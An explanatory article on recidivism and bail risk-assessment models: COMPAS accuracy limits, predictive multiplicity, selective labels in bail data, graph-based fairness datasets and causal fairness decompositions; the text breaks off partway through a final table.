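Every model had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white defendants. Farič and Bratko concluded that the limit on accuracy probably comes from the data and the problem itself, and suggested that unequal policing and economic inequality play a part. These inequalities could help explain why the errors differ by race. It is less clear why they would keep overall accuracy at two-thirds, and the experiment did not test their effect.

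Chance is a simpler explanation. A forecaster who knew each person's true probability of rearrest, r, would do best by predicting a new arrest whenever r is above 50%. The forecaster's accuracy would be the average of r or 1 − r, whichever is larger for each person. If half the defendants had a risk of 30% and the other half 70%, even this forecaster would be right only 70% of the time. The decision tree suggests that few groups in Broward have risks near 0% or 100%. Even among defendants over 45 with more than 20 priors, only 77% had a new arrest.

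Errors in the label further reduce the highest accuracy a tool can reach, because even one that identified every reoffender would appear wrong about those whom police did not arrest.

Limited information must also matter, because most of these models use mostly the same few facts. If several methods all rely on age and priors, their agreement shows only how much can be predicted from age and priors. COMPAS also uses other inputs, such as drug use, but they don't make it more accurate in Broward. In the LSI-R data, however, additional facts did improve the ranking.

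The 67% accuracy figure also depends on which version of the Broward data researchers use. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's model, trained for accuracy alone, was right for 74% of the people they tested it on from the corrected records. Most of the difference comes from the lower rate of new arrests in those records. Their model was nine or ten points more accurate than predicting no new arrest for everyone, which would be right for about 65% of the people tested. In ProPublica's file, the models with 67% accuracy beat the same prediction by about twelve points.

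Research on other populations also finds that complex models predict little better than simple ones. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review, found that logistic regression and random forests performed similarly, and reported a median AUC of 0.74. The median accuracy was 81%, but that can't be compared directly with the 67% in Broward, because accuracy is higher when the outcome is rare, even if the model is no better.

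### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even when models are equally accurate, the choice between them can decide how an individual defendant is labeled. Suppose two models are each wrong about 33 people out of 100. They agree about everyone if they are wrong about the same 33, but disagree about 66 people if their errors have no one in common.

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call such disagreement predictive multiplicity. They found the most accurate linear model for the Broward data, which had an error rate of about 33%, and then searched for every linear model whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. They measured two things:

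- **Ambiguity** is the share of people whose prediction at least one of the rival models would reverse. It was 44%.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of predictions that a single rival model would reverse. It was 17%.

For one defendant, the original model predicted a new arrest, while a rival model with the same error rate predicted none. A fairness test did not settle the choice of model either, because a search for the smallest racial gap in accuracy still left 102 models that were about equally good.

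For violent rearrest, ambiguity was 73% for Black defendants and 37% for white defendants, so Black defendants' labels depended more on the choice of model.

These figures describe the worst case, because for each person the program searched for a competing model that would reverse the prediction. When Marx and colleagues compared 1,100 models fitted by a standard method, the ambiguity was 10% and the discrepancy 7%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that competing models can also give the same person substantially different risk probabilities.

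### Should the lowest score count?

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines how much models disagree in a real prison system. It studies RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Staff consider RisCanvi's results when they advise on parole and prison conditions.

Singh and Castillo's data cover 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. Recidivism here means returning to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release, a stricter measure than a new arrest. They worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal definition into a program that labels each release. They also built simple scoring models in which progress towards rehabilitation can never raise a person's score.

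One study compared 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. For nearly 70% of the people released in 2019, all 78 models made the same prediction. Two models picked at random made the same prediction about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time. Predictions differed mostly for people close to the cutoff, although the models weighted the same facts quite differently.

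This is less disagreement than Marx and colleagues found in Broward, but the two studies measured it differently. Singh and Castillo counted disagreements only among the models their method produced. They did not search, person by person, for a model that would reverse that person's prediction, so the true ambiguity could be higher than 30%. Their fairness and rehabilitation requirements also ruled out some models that might have disagreed.

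Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the equally good models produces. In the TU Wien press release *Im Zweifel für das geringere Risiko* (idw, 2026), Singh argues that a higher score would be hard to justify if someone received it only because one of these models happened to be chosen. The proposal extends the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Singh and Castillo compare it to an automatic appeal, because prisoners usually can't see the scoring rule or find out that an equally good model would have rated them lower.

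They tested it on the 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom returned to prison:

| Method | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, as now used | 5% | 84% | 71.5% |
| One new scoring model | 43% | 17% | 64.6% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 28% | 31% | 71.2% |

RisCanvi's high accuracy is misleading because the tool labels almost everyone low risk and misses most of the people who return to prison. The lowest-score policy would wrongly label about 200 fewer of the 1,881 people high risk than one new scoring model would, but it would miss about 75 more who returned to prison. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this drawback for public safety.

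The gain in accuracy supports the policy less than it seems to. For releases between 2015 and 2018, the training data include only people who returned to prison, because the others had not yet completed five years of follow-up. ProPublica's two-year file has a similar flaw. About 55% of the people in the training data were recidivists, compared with 29% in the test data, so the models predicted too many returns, and any policy that lowered scores would have corrected some of this error. Singh and Castillo accept that the missing non-recidivists help explain the result, but argue that any tool trained on recent releases would have the same gap. A fairer test would compare their policy with a single model with its cutoff raised to flag the same number of people.

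The policy also needs a rule for which models to include. Adding a model can lower a person's lowest score but never raise it, so an agency could make the system more lenient by adding models.

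## How is the bail decision turned into a classification task?

Studies that apply prediction models to bail usually treat the judge's task as sorting defendants into two classes. A real bail decision has more than two possible outcomes, and no record shows which one was correct. Researchers must therefore decide which outcomes to merge, which later event to predict, and how to handle defendants who stayed in jail and had little chance to do anything wrong.

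### Four options, two classes

| What the judge orders | What happens before trial | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | The defendant goes free on a promise to return to court | Release |
| Release with conditions | The defendant goes free but has to report to an officer, for example | Release |
| Money bail | The defendant goes free after paying, and otherwise stays in jail | Depends on the study |
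| Detention | The defendant stays in jail | Detain |

Money bail fits neither class, because the judge sets the amount but release depends on whether the defendant can pay. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) covers 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences from a large urban prosecutor's office. Judges set bail for 31% of the defendants, and only 45% of those got out before trial. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) cites an estimate that people who cannot pay make up about a third of all pretrial detainees in the United States.

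Different papers can use the word "bail" for opposite classes. Jung and colleagues divided decisions into release on recognizance and bail, so bail was the harsher option. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) sorts defendants into "bail" and "no bail", where "bail" means that the person is safe to release. Neither division separates a small bail from an unaffordable one or includes a class for supervised release, which might suit someone of moderate risk better than jail or unconditional freedom.

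### From a prediction to a decision

Jung and colleagues worked through every step of turning the bail decision into a classification task for one jurisdiction. They first chose failure to appear at any later court date as the outcome. The choice was easy because the law there did not let judges consider public safety when setting bail.

Where judges weigh both the risk of a new crime and the risk of a missed court date, a researcher can combine the two into one label. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, used a risk model trained on data from 47,141 defendants whom courts had released before trial. Defendants violated the terms of release if they committed a new crime before trial or missed court, and 29.8% did so. The combined label is convenient, but it counts a missed court date the same as an assault.

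The next step is a risk model. Jung and colleagues took a third of their cases, kept the defendants whom judges had released on recognizance, and trained a random forest on 64 facts about the defendant and the charges, leaving out race. They also made a version that a judge could work out mentally. It began as a logistic regression on age and past failures to appear. They scaled the coefficients so that the largest was 10, then rounded them:

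| Age | Points | Past failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

A score does not tell a court where to draw the line, which depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let r be a defendant's chance of failing if released, M the cost of releasing someone who then fails, and N the cost of detaining someone who would have done nothing wrong. Release has an expected cost of r × M, and detention has an expected cost of (1 − r) × N. Detention is the cheaper choice when

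r > N / (M + N)

The threshold is 20% if a failure is four times as bad as a needless detention, and 50% if the two are equally bad. A classifier that picks the more likely class therefore treats jailing a harmless person and releasing someone who flees as equally bad, whether or not its designers intended that. The formula also assumes that a justified detention does no harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoided that assumption in their work on a single threshold by counting every detention as harmful.

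The last step is to turn the score into a decision. With a cutoff of 10.5 points, Jung and colleagues' rule releases a 40-year-old who has missed court twice (2 + 8 = 10) and sets bail for a 24-year-old who has missed it once (6 + 6 = 12). The random forest did no better than this rule, which they estimated would release 84% of defendants on recognizance instead of 69%, while raising the share who fail to appear only from 13.3% to 13.6%.

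Part of the gain came from consistency. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others only about half. Young defendants who had missed court at least four times went free about as often as older defendants who had missed it once.

The label in such a study records what happened rather than what the judge should have done. If a judge releases everyone whose risk of missing court is below 20%, and 100 of those people each have a 15% risk, the judge should expect about 15 of them to miss court. All 100 releases were right by the judge's own standard, but an accuracy measure counts those 15 as errors.

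### Where the Broward data fit badly

As Bao and colleagues pointed out, the two-year file covers the wrong period for a bail decision. Suppose staff score a woman in January 2013, her case closes that June, and police arrest her for a new offense in October 2014. She came to court and wasn't arrested again while on pretrial release, yet the file labels her a recidivist. A model trained on this label will treat her as someone the judge should have held.

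The label also leaves out failure to appear, so a defendant who fled but committed no other offence would be recorded as a success. Jung and colleagues studied a jurisdiction where flight was the only risk a judge could lawfully consider, so the Broward label would have been legally irrelevant there.

The scores have a similar problem. Northpointe designed a separate scale for pretrial release and, as Flores and colleagues objected, meant the recidivism scales for people on probation and parole. The recidivism scales still ranked Broward defendants moderately well by their chance of arrest over two years. But to apply a threshold, a judge needs an estimate of the risk over the next three months, and a 7 on the general scale doesn't provide one.

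The file is also a poor sample of the people a bail judge sees. ProPublica's rule on time in custody would usually exclude a defendant whom the court held until trial and then sent to prison for several years. The defendants whose detention was most in question are therefore the most likely to be missing. The data that Noti and Chen used fit the bail decision better, since everyone in them was released before trial and the outcome covers that period.

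### Outcomes that nobody observed

Even a dataset with the right outcome records it only for people whom a judge released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose judges release 70 of 100 defendants, and police rearrest 21 of the 70 before trial. The rearrest rate among released defendants is 30%. If judges had released all 100, the rate could be anywhere from 21%, if none of the other 30 were rearrested, to 51%, if all of them were. The records can't narrow that range without a further assumption.

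Jung and colleagues' figures show that recorded outcomes can be misleading. Among defendants released on recognizance, 15% failed to appear. Among those for whom judges set bail, 55% never got out, so they could hardly miss court. About 20% of those who did get out failed to appear (9/45), but the rate for the whole bail group was only 9%, which makes it look safer than the group released on recognizance.

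Detained defendants have little chance to miss court, so the data rarely show whether they would have appeared if released. Steging and Zbiegień used 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from 2016 to 2020, with failure to appear as the outcome. Where the court had denied bail, 0.01% of defendants failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died. Where the court had set bail but the defendant had not paid it in full, 0.7% failed to appear. Steging and Zbiegień treated the labels in both groups as unknown, along with those in most cases where the bond had ended for some other reason. They accepted a label as known if the defendant had posted bail or had lost it by missing court.

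They then compared five ways to handle the unknown labels. The earlier example of 100 defendants shows what each one does. Suppose half of the defendants have a criminal record. Judges release 45 of the 50 without a record, and police rearrest 9 of those 45 (20%). Judges release 25 of the 50 with a record, and police rearrest 12 of those 25 (48%).

| What the researcher does with the 30 detained people | What this assumes | Rate for all 100 |
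|---|---|---|
| Keeps the recorded outcome | None of them would have failed | 21% |
| Counts each detention as a failure | All of them would have failed | 51% |
| Leaves them out | They resemble the released group as a whole | 30% |
| Gives extra weight to released people of the kind that judges usually detain | They resemble released people with the same recorded facts | 34% |
| Copies outcomes from the most similar released people | Similar records mean similar behaviour | About 34% |

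The last two methods use more of the available information, but they fail if judges act on things that are not in the records. A judge might detain someone who threatened a witness in the courtroom. If the threat is not in the data, the model will compare that defendant with calmer people with the same age and record, and the estimate of 34% will be too low.

Steging and Zbiegień trained three types of model with each method. The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice of model. Leaving out the unknown cases gave nearly the same predictions as reweighting the known ones, while the other three methods gave clearly different ones. The charge and the type of attorney were among the top three predictors every time, but only nine of the top 15 predictors were common to all five methods.

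No test could identify the best method, because the true labels do not exist. All the models did poorly on the known cases, scoring between 9.8 and 11.5 on a measure where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. Steging and Zbiegień write that keeping the recorded labels did worst on these cases, but in their table, counting detentions as failures has the lowest score for every type of model. Keeping the recorded labels did best on the unknown cases, but this does not show that the method is better, because the test used the same doubtful labels.

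A court also could not read the models' outputs as risks and compare them with a threshold. Only 3.8% of defendants failed to appear, so Steging and Zbiegień trained each model on a sample in which half did. If a model learns from the recorded labels in such a sample, an output of 50% corresponds to a real risk of roughly 4%.

The two extreme methods are implausible as descriptions of defendants, but Steging and Zbiegień suggest using them as limits to test how far a result depends on the missing outcomes. If a proposed rule looks better than the judges at both extremes, the missing outcomes do not matter much.

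They also raise a legal problem with any label that a researcher fills in. A defendant can dispute a record of having missed court, but cannot prove what would have happened if the court had released them. Counting detentions as failures is also dangerous because it treats a past judge's suspicion of one defendant as evidence for suspecting later ones.

### Lenient judges and counterfactual models

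Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would detain, which reveals some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and police rearrest 21 of them, while a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 and police rearrest 30. If the lenient judge had released all 100, the rearrest rate would have been between 30% and 40%. If courts assign cases to judges at random, roughly the same range should hold for the strict judge's defendants. This is much narrower than the range of 21% to 51% calculated from the strict judge's releases alone.

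The same comparison can test a model. The researcher starts with the 90 people whom the lenient judge released and treats the 20 with the highest predicted risk as detained. That leaves 70 people, as many as the strict judge released, and the outcome is known for each. If police rearrested only 17 of these 70, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used this kind of comparison in 2017, and Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues did so in a 2018 study of New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. According to Steging and Zbiegień, the New York study suggested that bail decisions could be improved.

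The method requires cases to be assigned to judges more or less at random, and it can only test rules at least as strict as the most lenient judge. It also slightly overstates the model's performance, because the lenient judge had already detained the ten people who seemed most dangerous, perhaps for reasons that no dataset contains.

Coston and colleagues use counterfactual risk models, which estimate what would happen to a defendant under a given decision, such as release. A model trained on everyone's recorded outcomes may assign a low risk of missing court to the kinds of defendants judges detain, because detention kept those defendants from missing it.

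To evaluate their rule, Jung and colleagues trained a second, counterfactual model on another third of the cases. This model took the judge's decision as an input, so it could estimate each defendant's chance of failing to appear if released on recognizance and if bail was set. On the last third, they used the real outcome when the rule agreed with the judge and the model's estimate when the two disagreed. The rule releases 84% of defendants and judges released 69%, so at least 15% of the outcomes behind the 13.6% figure are estimates.

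These estimates rely on ignorability, the assumption that among defendants with the same recorded facts, those whom judges released and those for whom they set bail would have behaved alike. Jung and colleagues could not prove this, but they looked for signs that it was false. They repeated the analysis for each judge, reasoning that if important information was unrecorded, the estimates would vary with how often a judge's decisions matched the rule. They also calculated how much a hidden factor could change the result, and concluded that their findings held up. Their case is fairly strong for nonviolent offences in that jurisdiction, but it would be weaker for serious violence, where judges have more reason to rely on details that are not in a database.

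### The other "bail" dataset

Many machine-learning papers on fair bail decisions do not use the Broward data at all. They use a file of 18,876 defendants that Agarwal and colleagues turned into a graph in 2021. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*, list it among three widely used datasets for this kind of research. Its usual names are "Bail" and "Recidivism", and since it also has race as the protected attribute, a reader could easily take it for the COMPAS dataset. The two are different:

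| | Broward two-year file | State-court bail data |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 18,876 |
| Origin | One Florida county, 2013–2014 | Several US state courts, 1990–2009 |
| COMPAS scores | Yes | No |
| Released before trial | Not clearly marked | Everyone |
| Label | New arrest within two years | Descriptions conflict |

The table gives the origin reported by Agarwal and colleagues, who cite a 2015 article by Jordan and Freiburger, *The effect of race/ethnicity on sentencing*, about the type and length of sentences. Agarwal and colleagues do not explain how data for a study of sentencing came to include a label for crime after release on bail.

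They also describe the label inconsistently. In their main text, the model predicts whether a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, but in their appendix it predicts a "violent or nonviolent crime". Later papers moved further from the original. *Migrate Demographic Group For Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes the label as whether the defendant is "with bail". *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as deciding whether a defendant "deserves bail".

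Of the three readings of the label, only a new crime after release fits the rest of the description. The label cannot record who received bail, because by every account all 18,876 people did. It also cannot record who deserved bail, because that depends on how harmful each of the two errors is as well as on what the defendant did next.

Confusion over what a label of 1 means affects the fairness results. Many of these papers report an "equal opportunity" gap, which is the racial difference in the share of people with a true label of 1 whom the model also labels 1. If 1 means a new crime, the gap is the difference between races in how often the model correctly identifies reoffenders, which reflects false negative rates. If 1 means "bail", the gap is the difference in how often the model grants bail to defendants who would not reoffend, which reflects the rates at which they are wrongly predicted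 to reoffend (false positives). ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS was based largely on false positives. If a paper reports a small gap without defining the label, readers can't tell which of the two error rates is similar across races.

### Does the graph help?

A graph dataset links people to one another, and a graph neural network predicts each person's label partly from the records of those linked to them. This makes sense if the links carry information of their own, such as who committed crimes together. Agarwal and colleagues had no such information. They calculated how similar each pair of defendants was in criminal record and demographic details, and linked a pair if the similarity reached 60% of the maximum. The links therefore add no information beyond the 18 columns that the model already has.

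Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, tested whether such links were any use. They compared graph models with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that sees only a defendant's own columns:

| Model | Uses links | Accuracy | AUC | Racial gap in share labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | No | 88.1% | 0.91 | 0.8 points |
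| GCN, a standard graph network | Yes | 84.5% | 0.89 | 7.4 points |
| FairGNN, designed for fairness | Yes | 84.5% | 0.89 | 7.3 points |
| NIFTY, Agarwal and colleagues' method | Yes | 77.7% | 0.81 | 5.0 points |

The ordinary network was more accurate than the two methods designed for fairness and had a smaller racial gap in its predictions. Its equal opportunity gap was about the same as theirs, between 4 and 5 points. Agarwal and colleagues compared NIFTY only with other graph networks. NIFTY reduced the gap in that comparison, but the gap might not have arisen without the graph.

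Based on Qian and colleagues' counts, about 78% of the links join two defendants with the same outcome label, compared with about 53% if the links were random. But a defendant's own record already contains the facts that make linked defendants similar, and averaging it with the neighbours' records can make it less precise.

Other results are less one-sided. Hu and colleagues found that the MLP and the standard graph network ranked defendants equally well, with AUCs of 0.87, though the MLP again had the smaller racial gap (2.7 points against 7.4). The best version of their graph method beat the MLP on both measures, with an AUC of 0.89 and a gap of 1.0 point. Agarwal and colleagues tested a graph network called GraphSAGE, which reached an AUC of 0.91, the same as Qian and colleagues' MLP. Some graph methods evidently do well on these data, but the results do not show that they need the graph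 to do so.

Papers may be using different graphs. Agarwal and colleagues count 321,308 links, while Qian and colleagues count 311,870. The difference is exactly half the number of defendants, which suggests that the first count includes a link from each person to themselves. Hu and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both report 403,977 links among the same number of people, a difference too large for these self-links to explain.

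Qian and colleagues built a replacement, "New Bail", by removing 40,000 links and adding 39,000 others. On this version the standard graph network is right 92.2% of the time, and the MLP is still right 88.1% of the time. They used the labels to choose which kinds of link to add and remove, and all the added links join people of the same race with the same outcome. This makes the graph informative enough to test software on, but a court could not build it, because the court would have to know who was going to reoffend before deciding whom to release.

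## What causal graphs do fairness studies draw for COMPAS?

Researchers use error rates to compare people who are in the data, such as Black and white defendants with no new arrest. No data show whether a particular Black defendant would have received a different score if he had been white, which is a causal question. If his score would have differed, a further causal question is how race affected it. Race might have affected the score directly, or it might have affected how often police arrested him in the past, which then raised his score.

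Comparing error rates can't show whether a risk score reproduces racial bias in arrests. Chiappa and Isaac (2019) point out in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* that a tool that predicted every rearrest correctly would pass both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's, yet still reproduce any such bias. They conclude that both tests are wrong for COMPAS, so it doesn't matter that no realistic score can pass both. Their conclusion requires accepting that race affects arrests unfairly.

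Raw comparisons can also hide a causal effect. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, imagine an employer who hires applicants at these rates:

| | With a conviction | Without a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 20% |
| Women | 1% | 5% |

A conviction lowers everyone's chance of being hired. Suppose that half the applicants are men, and that 99% of the men but only 1% of the women have a conviction. The employer then hires 6.0% of the people with a conviction, who are nearly all men, and 5.2% of those without one, who are nearly all women, so convictions seem not to matter. If chance alone decided who had a conviction, the employer would hire 3.5% of people with one and 12.5% of people without. Sex is a confounder because it affects both convictions and hiring. A researcher has to know this to find the effect of a conviction, and the hiring records alone don't reveal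 it.

### The usual graph

Researchers write down such assumptions as a causal graph. An arrow means that one variable may directly affect another, and a missing arrow means that it does not. For the Broward data, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use this graph:

| Variables | Role | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Protected attribute | Arrows to the criminal record, the charge and the outcome |
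| Age and sex | Confounders | Arrows to the same variables, and a two-headed link with race |
| Juvenile offences, prior offences, charge degree | Mediators, which pass on part of the effect of race | Arrows to the outcome |
| Rearrest within two years, or the COMPAS score | Outcome | No outgoing arrows |

The two-headed link means that race is correlated with age and sex in the data, with no causal effect in either direction. For example, the Black defendants in Broward were younger on average than the white ones. Plečko and Bareinboim take no position on the history behind that pattern.

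The graph follows the standard fairness model, a template that the same two computer scientists set out in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022). The template groups variables by role, so a researcher need not decide, for example, whether juvenile offences affect adult ones. It still assumes no hidden common causes apart from those behind the two-headed link.

A "direct" effect in a causal graph is any effect that does not pass through another variable in the graph. For example, Chiappa and Isaac draw an arrow from race to rearrest, but they explain it by neighbourhood, which affects how often police patrol and stop people. The dataset does not record neighbourhood.

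### Three parts of a racial gap

A simple invented score shows how the graph divides a gap between groups:

score = 0.5 × race + 0.3 × priors − 0.08 × age

Race is 1 for a Black defendant and 0 for a white one. In the two-year file, Black defendants have an average of 4.4 priors and an average age of 32.7, while white defendants have an average of 2.6 priors and an average age of 37.7. For simplicity, we assume that age does not affect the number of priors.

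| Route | Difference between the groups | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: race to score | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Indirect: race to priors to score | 1.8 priors | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| Spurious: race linked with age, age to score | −5.0 years | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| Total | | | 1.44 |

"Spurious" here means that race does not cause the 0.40 difference between the groups' scores, though the difference is real. Deleting race from the formula would remove only the direct part and leave a gap of 0.94.

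The same model can also calculate how race affects one person's score. A 30-year-old Black man with five priors has a score of 0.5 + 1.5 − 2.4 = −0.4. He has 0.6 more priors than the average Black defendant. The model assumes that if he had been white, he would still have had 0.6 more priors than his group's average, for a total of 3.2. His age would be the same, because race does not affect it. His score would then be 0.96 − 2.4 = −1.44, so race raised it by 1.04, the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

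### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. In symbols,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. Here A is the protected attribute, X is everything else on record about the person, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received as a member of group a′. Calculating it takes the three steps in the example: infer the person's unrecorded characteristics from the data (0.6 priors above average), change the group, and recompute everything that the group affects.

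The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only variables that race does not affect. In the usual COMPAS graph, those are age and sex, which leaves out the criminal record. The age-only rule that Rudin and colleagues tested would be counterfactually fair despite its higher false positive rate for Black defendants, because the definition does not restrict the spurious part of a gap, meaning the part that race does not cause.

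A score can use part of the record if it corrects for race. In the linear example, it could use the number of priors a person has above the average for their race. The man would get 0.6 whether he was Black with 5 priors or white with 3.2. But the score would need his race as an input, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

Kusner and colleagues use an example from car insurance to show why leaving race out of a model can do harm. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race will overcharge that group. If the insurer instead uses both colour and race in a linear model, it can separate the two reasons for buying a red car, and its prices are counterfactually fair.

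In practice nobody knows the true equations, so Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, start from the standard graph and train a neural network to generate the record a person would have had in the other group. They penalise a second network whenever its prediction changes between the two records. Because the data do not uniquely determine the alternative record, they train several generators and apply the penalty for the least favourable one.

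### Fair and unfair paths

Under counterfactual fairness, race may not affect a prediction through any causal path. Nabi and Shpitser argue that discrimination often involves only some of these paths. They cite a US appeals court's 1996 definition, under which the question is whether an employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else had been the same. Researchers test for this by sending out identical résumés under names that sound white or Black.

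The matching quantity is a nested counterfactual, Y(a, M(a′)), which is the outcome if a person's race were a but the mediators M, such as the criminal record, had the values they would have under race a′. In the linear example, the man becomes white but keeps his five priors, and his score falls by only 0.5. To generalise this to a path-specific effect, the researcher changes race along the chosen paths and holds it at its original value along all the others.

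Nabi and Shpitser remove an unfair effect by looking for the probability distribution closest to the real data in which that effect is zero or within set limits. They call this distribution a "fair world" and make predictions from it, but new defendants come from the real world, so their records must be translated first. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes limitations of this procedure and proposes changes. Chiappa's path-specific counterfactual fairness (2019) applies the idea to individuals. Under this definition, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person's race differed only along the unfair paths.

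### The general definitions

Real scores are rarely linear, and a prior offence may count for more at one age than at another. Zhang and Bareinboim published definitions in 2018 that work for any equations. Let x₀ be white, x₁ Black and W the mediators. The direct, indirect and spurious effects are

DE = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀] − E[Y(x₀) | x₀]

IE = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀] − E[Y(x₁) | x₀]

SE = E[Y(x₁) | x₀] − E[Y(x₁) | x₁]

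and the gap between the groups is DE − IE − SE. E[… | x₀] is an average over white defendants. The definitions amount to a sequence of four averages, which for the linear score are:

| Whose average, and under what change | Score relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| White defendants as they are | 0 |
| White defendants, with race changed for the direct arrow only | 0.50 |
| White defendants, with race changed for the record too | 1.04 |
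| Black defendants as they are | 1.44 |

The direct effect is the step from the first row to the second. Zhang and Bareinboim measure the other two steps in reverse, which makes IE −0.54 and SE −0.40, so the formula subtracts them. The middle two rows depend on the graph, while the first and last come straight from the data.

### Estimates for rearrest and for the score

Plečko and Bareinboim estimated the three effects on the Broward data in their 2023 study, comparing white defendants with everyone else. The table gives each effect's contribution to the gap in percentage points, with signs turned so that the parts add up, and 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

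| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest | −0.1 (±2.6) | 5.1 (±1.2) | 3.2 (±1.5) | 8.2 |
| Northpointe's prediction | 6.0 (±3.0) | 7.7 (±1.5) | 3.8 (±1.6) | 17.5 |
| Their own predictor | −0.7 (±1.1) | 0.2 (±2.0) | 2.8 (±1.2) | 2.3 |

After adjustment for age, sex and criminal record, race had no detectable direct effect on rearrest, but it had a direct effect of 6 points on Northpointe's prediction. COMPAS does not use race, so this effect presumably comes from information missing from the files, such as answers about work and drug use.

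Plečko and Bareinboim judge these numbers according to which paths are acceptable. They borrow the idea of business necessity from US discrimination law, under which an employer may be allowed to use a trait that differs between groups if the job requires it. Race must have no effect on the prediction along a forbidden path. Its effect on the prediction along a permitted path must equal its effect on the actual outcome, so that the tool does not exaggerate a real difference.

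They then imagine a hearing in which a Broward court permits the spurious path, through age and sex, but forbids the direct and indirect paths. Northpointe's score fails on both forbidden paths and passes on the spurious one, since 3.8 is not significantly different from 3.2. The predictor they built passes on all three, after they adjusted the data to remove the direct and indirect effects of race before making predictions.

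The direct effect of 6 points would be a problem for Northpointe even if the court had permitted every path, because the effect on rearrest is about zero. The larger indirect effect is weaker evidence, because labels can magnify small differences in risk. The total effect of 17.5 points is close to the gap in higher-risk labels in the two-year file (52% of non-white and 35% of white defendants). If everyone in one group had a 48% risk and everyone in another had a 52% risk, a 50% cutoff would label the whole second group higher-risk and nobody in the first.

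Plečko and Bareinboim also varied the ruling on which causal paths were permitted. When every path was forbidden, their predictor came closest to equal average predictions for the two groups but was furthest from predictive parity, the standard that Northpointe defended. When the indirect and spurious paths were both permitted, it came closest to predictive parity, was furthest from equal average predictions, and was most accurate. Choosing between the two standards therefore means choosing which paths to permit, with options in between.

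### What it costs to remove a path

In a follow-up, *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) measured how much accuracy a predictor loses when it must ignore a path. They trained neural networks that removed none, some or all of the three effects. The accuracy lost by removing one effect depends on which others are already gone, so they averaged the loss over the six possible orders of removal.

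On the Broward data, removing the indirect effect lowered AUC by around 12% and narrowed the racial gap in predictions by 5 percentage points. Removing the spurious effect lowered AUC by about 6% and narrowed the gap by 3 points, a slightly larger narrowing relative to the AUC lost. Removing the direct effect barely reduced AUC.

The linear example helps explain why removing race's indirect effect reduces accuracy so much. A formula that uses only race and priors must give priors a weight of zero to block the effect of race along both paths. It then ignores all differences in defendants' records, including the difference between a white defendant with one prior and a white defendant with ten. Some of the lost accuracy may also be in predicting what police do rather than who offends.

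### Fair tuning

Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, treat age and sex as protected attributes as well as race. They forbid all three from affecting the prediction directly but permit any effect through prior offences and charge degree. Because age has too many possible values for pairwise group comparisons to be convenient, they use rates of change instead. The prediction must not change with age when the record is held fixed, and each extra prior offence must raise the prediction by as much as it raises the real risk.

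They prove that a predictor can meet both conditions only if the forbidden and permitted variables do not interact. Suppose an extra prior adds four points to the risk of a 20-year-old and two points to the risk of a 50-year-old. A score that cannot use age directly must add the same amount for both, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

Where the conditions conflict, their method looks for a compromise. It first trains an unconstrained neural network, then retrains it with one penalty for direct effects and another for changing the permitted effects. They applied it to the Black and white defendants in the Broward data:

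| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Direct effects left | Distortion of permitted effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 69% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
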